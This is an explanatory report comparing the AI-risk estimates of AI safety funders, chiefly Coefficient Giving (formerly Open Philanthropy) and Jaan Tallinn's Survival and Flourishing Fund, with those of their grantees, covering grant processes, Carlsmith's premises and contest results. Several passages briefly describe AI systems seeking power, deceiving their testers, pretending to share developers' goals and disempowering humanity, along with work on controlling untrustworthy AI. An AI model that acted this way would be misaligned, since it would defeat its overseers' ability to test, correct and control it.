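# Comparing AI Safety Grantees' Risk Estimates with Those of Their Funders

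## What is being compared, and why

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm on a very large scale, up to the loss of human control over it or human extinction. The field includes technical research on making AI systems do what people want, measuring what the systems can do, training newcomers, and policy work. AI companies do some of this work themselves, and nonprofits funded by a small number of philanthropists do much of the rest.

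Some staff at the largest funder, and some donors, have published their own estimates of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe and of when advanced AI will arrive, as have people at the organisations they fund. Comparing an organisation's figures with those of its funders is a simple check on its public claims, because it shows whether the organisation sounds more alarmed than its funders, about as alarmed, or less.

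A *funder* here is any foundation, fund or individual donor that pays for AI safety work. A *grantee* is an organisation or person that has received money from a particular funder. The date of a grant matters because a group that took one grant in 2019 may have no reason to care what that funder thinks now.

### Who pays

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient also works on global health and farm animal welfare, but its AI funding has been catching up fast. Its commitments to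 technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (roughly, training people and growing organisations) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to figures in its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

For the other funders the handiest source is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list from an organisation that is itself a small funder. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. The eight largest, as of November 2026:

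| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the money comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Its large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M | A pool of more than a dozen donors |
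| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | A pool of several donors |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund adds up two whole funds from the public grants database. Including the five smaller funders on the list, the 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion. Some of that is counted twice because these funders also give to one another, but Coefficient clearly accounts for more than half.

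Funding is more concentrated than the number of rows suggests. Moskovitz gives through Coefficient, Lightcone Commons, and SFF's main 2026 round, where he covers $29.03 million and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, covers $34.10 million. An organisation with grants from three of these funders may still get most of its money from two people.

### How a grant happens

At Coefficient, a staff member called the grant investigator looks into an organisation, often after approaching it first, and decides whether to recommend a grant. A typical grant then needs active sign-off from only one other person, and a donor, usually Good Ventures, pays. Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz chose not to hire their own staff at Good Ventures and helped set up a separate research body whose recommendations other donors could also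 use.

Coefficient took only 12 days from its first conversation with an institute's founder to approve $10 million for the institute, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Bigger grants also depend on recommendations from a few named people. Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on "AI control", which means safely using AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

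At SFF, by contrast, twelve part-time recommenders, two of them anonymous, divided up the main 2026 round, and around forty other people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for faster grants.

This makes "the funder's view" ambiguous. When Mendel recommends a grant and Moskovitz pays for it, either person's risk estimate could serve for comparison, and the two may differ. At Coefficient, the investigator's estimate is probably more informative, now that so few other people have to approve a grant. At SFF, the recommenders change and some are anonymous, so the donor's estimate is usually the only one available.

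### What the numbers are numbers of

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not anyone dies. People who work on the subject distinguish the two. For example, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better methods, but only that most people "could die" if that happens.

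*p(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but speakers use it to mean different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* includes three examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has given 10% to 20% for AI causing human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's number is the highest, but his event is the vaguest, so we can't conclude that he is more worried than Hubinger about everyone dying.

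A *timeline* is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive, often given as the year by which the forecaster thinks it has a 50% chance of having arrived. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, though definitions vary.

These probabilities are personal judgments. An airline's accident rate can be calculated by counting flights and crashes, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Someone who says 10% has weighed arguments, analogies and partial evidence and picked a number that seems to fit, and a colleague with the same evidence can say 2% or 60% without making an arithmetic error. Axios wrote that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology. So a gap as large as 5% to 80% is meaningful, but the difference between a grantee's 10% and a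 funder's 15% means very little. Timelines are a little easier to check, because events gradually confirm or contradict them.

### Two opposite suspicions

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The headline of Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) described it as a 7,000-word manifesto attacking "doomers". Andreessen says the people sounding the alarm are "paid to be doomers", a phrase quoted by the critical blog Disconnect. He also has a financial stake in the debate. TIME reported that his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023.

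The charge against grantees is that they exaggerate. An organisation that exists to reduce a risk will find it easier to raise money if the risk looks large. This can happen without anyone lying. A researcher makes a mild remark about danger, gets attention and perhaps a grant, and makes a stronger remark the next time.

There is a partial answer in Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, though Scott Alexander was replying to a related accusation, that AI companies talk up the danger for profit. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half put at least a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Most of those people presumably had no AI safety grant either, so a figure of 10% is not something a person has to be paid to say. The survey is much less help to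 a grantee whose public figure is 80%. (Alexander is not quite a bystander, since Manifund lists him among the evaluators who recommend grants for Lightcone Commons.)

The opposite suspicion is that grantees play down the danger. Its best-known source is *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as very likely to kill everyone. He argues that Open Philanthropy expected AGI too late and put the chance of ruin too low, and that those beliefs controlled its funding. His main evidence is two staff reports from around 2020, one with a median date for AGI about thirty years away and one that put the risk at about 5%. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these were representative, and he took this to mean that MIRI should address those premises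 if it wanted money.

Yudkowsky criticizes the funder and does not accuse particular grantees of shading their figures. But an applicant who needs the grant and knows which premises the investigator holds has a reason to sound as if he shares them. The evidence is thin, consisting of Yudkowsky's memory of conversations, in a post that asks insiders to prove him wrong. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), however, Alexander Berger warns against the "trap" of a funder that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". A grantee with a renewal coming up might not want to rely on this stated intention. Yudkowsky has also become a Lightcone Commons evaluator since the years he describes, so at least some of Moskovitz's money now passes through someone with a very high risk estimate.

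### What each suspicion implies for the figures

Suppose a funder's staff put the risk at 10%, and the head of a grantee organisation privately believes it is 30%. If she is candid, she says 30% in public, and the gap between the two estimates is 20 points, which is their real disagreement. If she exaggerates and says 50%, the gap grows to 40 points. If she plays the danger down and says 15%, it shrinks to 5 points.

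Grantees who exaggerate risk should give estimates well above their funders', while those who play it down should give estimates close to their funders'. Neither is a reason for a grantee to estimate less risk than the funder does. The same applies to timelines, with earlier dates in place of higher probabilities.

The example also shows why the gap between a grantee's estimate and the funder's can't by itself reveal whether the grantee is misreporting. The candid 30% is already three times the funder's figure, and a grantee who matches the funder's 10% may be understating the risk or may simply agree, for any of several innocent reasons. Telling these cases apart requires some evidence of what the grantee privately believes. Anonymous surveys are the obvious source, since people who exaggerate in public should give lower numbers there and people who play the danger down should give higher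 ones. Estimates from comparable people who never took the funder's money would also help. If those are well above the grantees' estimates, that is some evidence that the grantees are playing the danger down.

How plausible each suspicion is depends on the audience. A grant investigator who has spent years on the question and settled on 10% is unlikely to pay more because an applicant says 80%, and may well mark the applicant down for poor judgement. Exaggerating makes more sense with people who have no settled figure, such as the public, legislators, journalists and donors new to the field. Since Coefficient supplies more than half the money, its grantees are probably more tempted to move their estimates towards the funder's than away from it, though this is a guess based on their incentives.

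### Why a funder's figure is not the right answer

The funder's figure is a benchmark only for agreement, so a grantee whose estimate is far above it is not necessarily wrong. The people who produce the funder's figure have their own reasons to lean one way or the other.

Andreessen's complaint applies almost word for word to grantmakers who work on AI risk, since they are also paid for that work and have budgets to defend. In the letter, Berger mentions that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds. An AI team that estimated the danger at one in a million would have trouble keeping a billion dollars.

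Outside donors might also affect a funder's estimates, though it is hard to say whether they do or in which direction. Smith reports that Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic executives and is likely to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create. Berger told him, "We’re definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." In October 2026 Coefficient announced that, to keep their policy funding independent, it and Good Ventures would by default donate their shares in the for-profit AI companies they invest in to a malaria charity.

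The two parties aren't fully separate either. Berger notes in his letter that three of Coefficient's longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy left in 2025, and he names research nonprofits as good places for that sort of work. He also discloses that his wife had joined the staff of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient has funded since 2019.

A funder can also pay for work without sharing the worry behind it. Berger told Smith that the original case for AI safety was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". By that reasoning, a funder who puts the risk at 5% can consistently support a grantee who puts it at 90%, and the grant doesn't show that either has persuaded the other.

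A funder's estimates can also be wrong. Berger writes that over the past year he has been struck by how much more accurate people with short AGI timelines have been than he was. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, and it did not. Anyone who had used his expectations as the standard in 2024 would have judged a grantee with short timelines to be alarmist.

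## Finding the estimates of Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving staff

Coefficient Giving has no official p(doom). The best starting point for its staff's views is Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, an annotated list compiled before the organisation changed its name. Open Philanthropy warned readers not to take the writings as its "institutional view" on AI, saying that "no such view exists" because programme staff and grantees often disagree. Any figure for this funder is therefore one person's answer to a particular question on a particular date.

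The list shows who wrote what but rarely gives their estimates. Among the entries on risk, only Ajeya Cotra's includes anything like a probability, the phrase "more likely than not". Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk ends in an explicit calculation, but its entry omits the result. Readers therefore have to open the documents themselves. Other places to check are posts that staff write under their own names on the Effective Altruism Forum (the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible), interviews, and the rules of an essay contest that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023.

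Most of the longer documents came from a single team, Worldview Investigations. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the team was just starting up when he joined in early 2019, and that its job was to examine the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", where "AI bad" covered catastrophe. The team wanted to write so that an outsider who didn't trust the staff could follow the reasoning and either accept it or point out the mistake, as in GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets. This makes the documents useful as benchmarks, since they give the reasoning behind the estimates.

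### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith broke one route to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results. The premises are about what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do.

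| | Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier ones hold | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
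| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. The figure leaves out other ways AI could go badly, such as by giving the wrong people too much power.

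He was least confident in the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. He thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing should catch many problems unless the system deceives its testers. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control, and that the world might start responding effectively at that point.

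If both of those numbers rise from 40% to 60% and nothing else changes, the overall estimate goes from 5.1% to 11.6%. Carlsmith ran a similar check with his own low-end and high-end values and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his estimate to ">10%". The note gives only the new total and leaves the six probabilities as they were, so readers have to guess what changed. Expecting advanced AI sooner can't easily explain the increase alone, because even if the first two premises were certain, the other four would multiply to 9.9%. Unless the extra point or two for other scenarios made up the difference, he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises.

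Yudkowsky, who objects to Open Philanthropy's low estimates, thinks the report's method is at fault. In a December 2025 post, he calls the report a blatant case of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". The idea is that splitting an outcome into many steps can lower an author's estimate without the author noticing. On this view, people hesitate to give any single step a 95% probability, and when they reach step five, they don't fully imagine a world in which steps one to four have already happened.

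Carlsmith had discussed this objection in the report, citing Yudkowsky. He gave a version with only three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which also comes to about 5%, but conceded that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also argued that lumping steps together can hide how many things have to go wrong. Both points seem fair. His later revision gives Yudkowsky's objection some support, since he decided within about a year that his first estimate was too low, but it doesn't show that multiplying the premises caused the error.

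Accounts differ on whether the original 5% was typical of Open Philanthropy. When Carlsmith posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the forum, he wrote that it reflected his "personal (rough, unstable) views" and not the institution's. Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him the opposite. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, one commenter remembers thinking the paper's low estimate was "silly" and believes that most people working on AI risk grants at Open Philanthropy had higher estimates. Another says that, as far as they could tell, most of the AI safety money went towards scenarios with a risk above 10% or with shorter timelines than the published reports suggested. These recollections are also several years old and about as reliable as Yudkowsky's. The disagreement is partly about what "representative" means. A grantmaker who thinks the risk is 5% can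 still choose projects for scenarios in which it is 30%, because the money matters most in those scenarios.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, also replying to Yudkowsky, saw the reports as earnest attempts by people at a big funder to work things out in public, and thought this mattered more than any confusion about whether the funder endorsed them. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest, but thinks their beliefs were influenced by what their own funders and friends would receive well, and that this was a harder problem than they realised. Carlsmith had raised a similar concern about his own report, though about a bias toward higher estimates. He wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, as was he, and that he had tried "hazily" to correct for this in his numbers.

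By November 2025, when he left for Anthropic, Carlsmith was writing in stronger terms. He put the chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic destroys "the entire future of the human species" at "double-digit". This is less precise than the 2021 figure, since it could mean 10% or 90% and he gave no date. He also wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at a level of risk that a prudent civilisation would accept, and that a year spent working out the most promising plan he could find had made him more pessimistic. He showed the post to the communications staff of both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it, but said that he spoke only for himself.

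### Cotra, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser

Cotra's best-known statement about risk is conditional. The title of Cotra (2022), *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, contains most of the conditions. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy summarises her as arguing that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if companies race to train the most powerful systems they can and do so in what she considers the most straightforward way.

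Cotra's "more likely than not" means a probability above 50% if companies race, take the easiest route and add no specific safeguards. Her overall probability of takeover could be far lower if she thought companies would probably slow down or take precautions, and the essay's headline claim doesn't include how likely she thought that was. People who quote her as putting AI takeover above 50% without these conditions are misquoting her.

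Her view matters more than most because she later controlled funding. When the careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed her on its podcast in October 2025, the host introduced her as a senior advisor who had led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024. Hers is a natural estimate to use for a technical safety grant made in 2024. Rob Wiblin noted when he posted the interview that she has since moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

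Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years. In late 2022 he considered a scenario in which an AI company believes it can build transformative AI within about a year, and asked how the hopes and the dangers would balance out. He thought nobody was in a position to know, but said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. A commenter quoted this passage in reply to Yudkowsky. The range describes the opinions Karnofsky considered reasonable, not the uncertainty in his own estimate, and his best guess could have been anywhere inside it.

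The other commenters disagreed about how useful the range was. One found the lower limit helpful but the upper limit "weirdly unhelpful", presumably because it excluded people like Yudkowsky. In a reply, someone who appears to be Karnofsky accepted that commenter's account of his earlier view and said that if he gave a similar range today, the top would be lower, perhaps around 50%. He didn't mention the bottom, and he acknowledged that the change moves him further from Yudkowsky.

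Karnofsky had also disagreed with Yudkowsky in *Success without dignity*, where he wrote that humanity has a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the communities and research fields working on misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence. "Nontrivial" could mean 10% or 60%, so the passage rules out little except near-certain doom. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* records that he helped run the organization until July 2023. He left in 2024 and now works at Anthropic.

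Luke Muehlhauser, whose team makes the AI governance and policy grants, has given two estimates of the risk from AI. His *inside view* is based on his own reasoning, before he takes account of anyone else's. He says that since 2010 this view has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone probably dies or is severely disempowered. His *all-things-considered view* is his final estimate, which also gives weight to comparable past cases and to the judgment of many others who have thought about the subject. It is more agnostic, and the probability hasn't consistently been high enough for him to say "probably".

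He wrote this on the Effective Altruism Forum while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft, so it dates from between November 2024 and July 2025. He called it a personal view because Open Philanthropy had no single view. If "probably" means more than 50%, his all-things-considered figure has been below 50% at least some of the time, though he doesn't say by how much. Like Cotra's, his answers are conditional. They assume that someone builds superintelligence under roughly current conditions.

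Muehlhauser was responding to a suspicion, like those described earlier, that people in his circle soften their statements about AI risk to suit polite company. He thinks the gap between him and Yudkowsky comes less from social pressure than from disagreement over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology. He also said that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make that argument loudly and often. This is somewhat reassuring for a governance grantee with a very high estimate, since Muehlhauser helps decide on the grants. But an applicant could reasonably wonder whether every other investigator agrees.

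Anyone who compares a grantee's estimate with Muehlhauser's has to choose between his inside view and the estimate he gives after deferring to other people. Most grantees publish one number without saying which kind it is. An advocate who says 70% based on her own arguments may share his inside view, and the apparent gap between them may come entirely from his deference to others.

### The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest

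The only published range for a group of staff comes from a competition. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for six essays that influenced the organisation's thinking. Entrants could address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by people losing control of an AGI system, assuming that somebody develops AGI by 2070. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less.

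The judges were all Open Philanthropy employees. According to the contest page (Open Philanthropy, 2023), Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants would not write for any one judge's beliefs. It did publish the range of the judges' probabilities, which ran from about 5% to about 50% on the second question.

That is a tenfold difference among people who worked for the same funder and answered the same question, and it is the best evidence that "no such view exists" was more than a formality. The range has serious limits as a benchmark, though. Nobody outside knows how many judges there were, or whether most of them were near 10% or near 40%. The panel included staff from both the Longtermism team, which covered AI, and the Global Health and Wellbeing team, so the judges at 5% and 50% may never have handled an AI grant.

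One sentence on the same page fits awkwardly with the disclaimers. Open Philanthropy told entrants that its published work on AI "broadly represents the views of the panel", and a footnote named Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, another member of the research team. So at least in 2023, the organisation was willing to tell outsiders that a handful of authors roughly represented what its people thought. This makes Yudkowsky's memory of hearing something similar in person about Cotra and Carlsmith more believable, and it is a decent reason to use these authors as a benchmark for that period.

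For comparison, Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities imply a risk of about 8% if APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 (his overall estimate of 5.1% divided by the 65% he gives his first premise). The conditions aren't identical, but this would put the best-known published figure near the bottom of the panel's range.

The rules gave two-thirds of the marks to how much an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and a third to how well it clarified the concepts. Some people objected before the deadline. One asked for outside judges, arguing that Open Philanthropy had strong and unusual views about AI. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, replied that he worried about groupthink too and that the organisers had considered outside judges. But he said the aim was to change the organisation's own thinking, which outsiders would have found hard to judge.

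Schukraft (2023) announced the winners, chosen from 135 entries, on 29 September 2023 in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The two first prizes of $50,000 went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI within 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who criticized an argument for catastrophe based on an analogy with evolution. David Wheaton won a second prize for an essay that put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, at under 1% by default. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other for trying to derive starting probabilities for catastrophe from comparable cases. Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI trained to imitate humans is probably safe. The other third prize went to Bates for *Dissolving AI Risk*, which puts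 the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Good Ventures' grant record, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), lists $225,000 for the prizes.

Open Philanthropy awarded a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament held in 2022. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The participants who were generalist forecasters with strong track records, often called superforecasters, were much less worried about AI than Open Philanthropy's staff were. The institute was already a grantee, with $6.3 million over three years recommended in December 2022. So a grantee won a prize for publishing estimates well below its funder's, although the estimates were the forecasters' and not the institute's.

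At least five of the six winning essays argued for less danger or later AI, and some readers concluded that Open Philanthropy had become less worried. One was "really quite upset" that the organisation seemed to be relaxing just as the problem had become most urgent, and asked it to state its current views at the top of the announcement. The announcement did say that the judges did not endorse every conclusion, and that in some cases they had liked an essay for arguing crisply for something they thought was false. On 30 September Schukraft added that the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He wrote that the contest was looking for the best challenges to the judges' worldview, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical than the judges.

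That explains only part of the pattern. A judge at 5% could also be persuaded that the risk is higher, and a good argument for 40% should have been worth at least as much to that judge as a good argument for 1%. Yudkowsky complained in December 2025 that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the money to critiques arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, and that reality then went the other way. He is right about which way the prizes leaned. Whether this was predictable is harder to say, since it depends on what the other 129 entries were like. If the best of the alarming essays mostly repeated arguments the judges had known for years, those essays would have scored badly under the rules even if the judges were unbiased.

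The announcement of the contest's winners gives no probabilities from after the judging. Another reader asked whose mind had changed and how, but got no answer, at least in that announcement. The range of 5% to 50% is therefore the judges' opinion before they read the entries.

### The figures in order, and who is still there

| Who, and role at the time | Date | Question | Answer | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
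| Joe Carlsmith, researcher | April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% | Above 10% in May 2022; "double-digit", with no date, in November 2025 |
| Ajeya Cotra, researcher, later grantmaker | 2022 | AI takeover, if companies race and take the easiest path without specific countermeasures | More likely than not | Now at METR |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder | Late 2022 | AI takeover, if transformative AI comes very soon | No sympathy for estimates under 10% or over 90% | Top end perhaps 50% in December 2025 |
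| Anonymous contest judges | Early 2023 | Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | About 5% to 50% | No later range in the winners' announcement |
| Luke Muehlhauser, governance grantmaker | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Death or severe disempowerment of everyone, if anyone builds superintelligence under near-current conditions | Inside view: probably. All things considered: more agnostic | Still recommending grants |

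The table mostly lists former staff. Carlsmith and Karnofsky are at Anthropic, and Cotra is at METR. Carlsmith mentions that Davidson left in early 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation, and that Lukas Finnveden, another member of the research team, went to Redwood Research, one of the largest grantees. Muehlhauser is the only person in the table who still recommends grants at Coefficient. Jake Mendel, Matt MacDermott and Catherine Brewer, who have recommended some of its biggest recent AI grants, don't appear on the list of key staff writings.

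Alexander Berger, the chief executive, has spoken about risk more recently than any of them, in the September 2026 interview with Smith, but he didn't give a probability. It would be a mistake to quote his remark about "a low probability, but a really big outcome" as Coefficient's current p(doom), because it describes the organisation's thinking about ten years ago. He had also just said that AI "might shape everything", so the low probability may be the chance of AI transforming the world, with catastrophe as only one possible result.

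Berger sounds much less relaxed about the present. He told Smith that the early bets on AI safety "have aged really well", and that the world was now seeing exactly what his colleagues had predicted many years before. Smith adds that Berger had joined the organisation a bit sceptical of its interest in subjects like AI. So his opinion has probably moved towards that of his more worried colleagues, but any number put on it would be a guess. Coefficient's fast-growing AI budget is not a basis for estimating it either, because a funder can spend more without changing its view of the danger if it has more money or better projects to choose from.

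For grants made in 2021 to 2023, a reader can use Carlsmith's figures and the judges' range with some confidence. For 2026, the available evidence is Muehlhauser's pair of answers, recent remarks by people who have left, and Berger's tone. The organisation may have more evidence internally. Schukraft wrote during a hiring round that his team, which compares the causes the organisation funds, might periodically survey senior staff on questions such as p(doom) to learn how their answers were distributed. If such a survey exists, its median and spread would be a better benchmark than anything in the table.

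## Finding the estimates of Jaan Tallinn and other large donors

Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), has given numerical estimates of AI risk in at least two interviews, three years apart. The estimates address different questions, and neither interview gives a plain p(doom).

### What Tallinn has said

In April 2023, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Nathan Labenz interviewed Tallinn for *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Labenz asked Tallinn for the odds of a serious catastrophe in the next 2, 5 or 10 years.

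Tallinn estimated the risk per model generation instead of per year. He put the chance of a "life ending disaster" at 1% to 50% "per 10x-ing of compute", meaning each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train models. He summarized the range as 7%, its geometric mean (the square root of 0.01 × 0.50). He said these increases were happening every 6 to 18 months and that five or six more were probably possible, at which point "we are more likely dead than not".

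That conclusion doesn't follow from the 7%. If every step carries the same risk r, the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 7% per step, the total risk is about 35% after six steps and passes 50% only after ten. Passing 50% in six steps would require a risk of about 11% per step. Tallinn may have expected later steps to be more dangerous, or he may have estimated the total in his head during the podcast. The ends of his range give totals of 6% and 98% after six steps, which covers nearly every estimate in the field. The most useful figure from the interview is 7% per tenfold step.

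He was also assuming that nobody stopped the scaling. If the world couldn't constrain the big training runs, he told Labenz, "then we're just going to die", and he called this a fairly confident prediction. He thought an actual pause was possible and gave it "double digit uncertainties both ways". His overall risk estimate in 2023 therefore depended heavily on a second probability that he left almost completely open. (The Future of Life Institute's *Special* is the same conversation on the institute's own podcast, so the two recordings count as one source.)

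In late April 2026, Tallinn was a guest on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold (not to be confused with the funder Manifund). When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said he tries not to be very explicit about it because he doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy or sabotage his own efforts to lower the number by committing to one. He then said that in a hypothetical world where he gives up on AI risk completely and spends his time dancing, we are probably "80% doomed or something".

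The 80% is Tallinn's guess at the risk without his own work, so quoting it as "Tallinn's p(doom) is 80%" isn't quite right. If he thinks his work helps, his real estimate is lower, though probably not by much, since he is one donor among several. But later in the same interview he said "sign uncertainties are everywhere" in AI safety, because much of the field's technical research has also helped make AI more capable. So the 80% is a rough ceiling at best. He didn't say what counted as doomed or by when, so it would be a mistake to compare it with the 35% implied by his 2023 figures and conclude that his estimate has doubled.

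Tallinn told Manifold that advanced AI is probably "years, not decades" away, and that he mostly defers to *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project. The project is also one of his grantees, and SFF recommended about $2 million of his money for it in 2025. Because he mostly defers to the project's scenario, his dates are not fully independent of the project's, which limits what a comparison between them can show.

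Tallinn's worries about risk also came from a future grantee. He came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings near the end of his time at Skype, met him in 2009, looked for holes in his arguments, found none and sent money. When Tallinn and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, agree, it is more likely that MIRI persuaded Tallinn years ago than that MIRI adjusts its views to suit him.

### The people who choose Tallinn's grants

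Tallinn doesn't pick most of his grantees himself. SFF uses a method called the S-Process, in which each recommender enters a "marginal utility function" for every applicant, estimating how much good the next dollar would do there given how much the applicant already has. Tallinn enters similar functions for the recommenders, based on how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software uses these functions to simulate many ways of delegating the money. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their numbers during the round, and Tallinn can make some final adjustments.

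A grant from SFF therefore depends on what the recommenders think of an organisation and on how much Tallinn trusts those recommenders. Even if he published an exact p(doom), that number would be only part of the benchmark for comparing grantees' estimates.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve recommenders. The recommenders worked in three tracks (Main, Fairness and Freedom) and recommended $34.33 million in total. About $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025).

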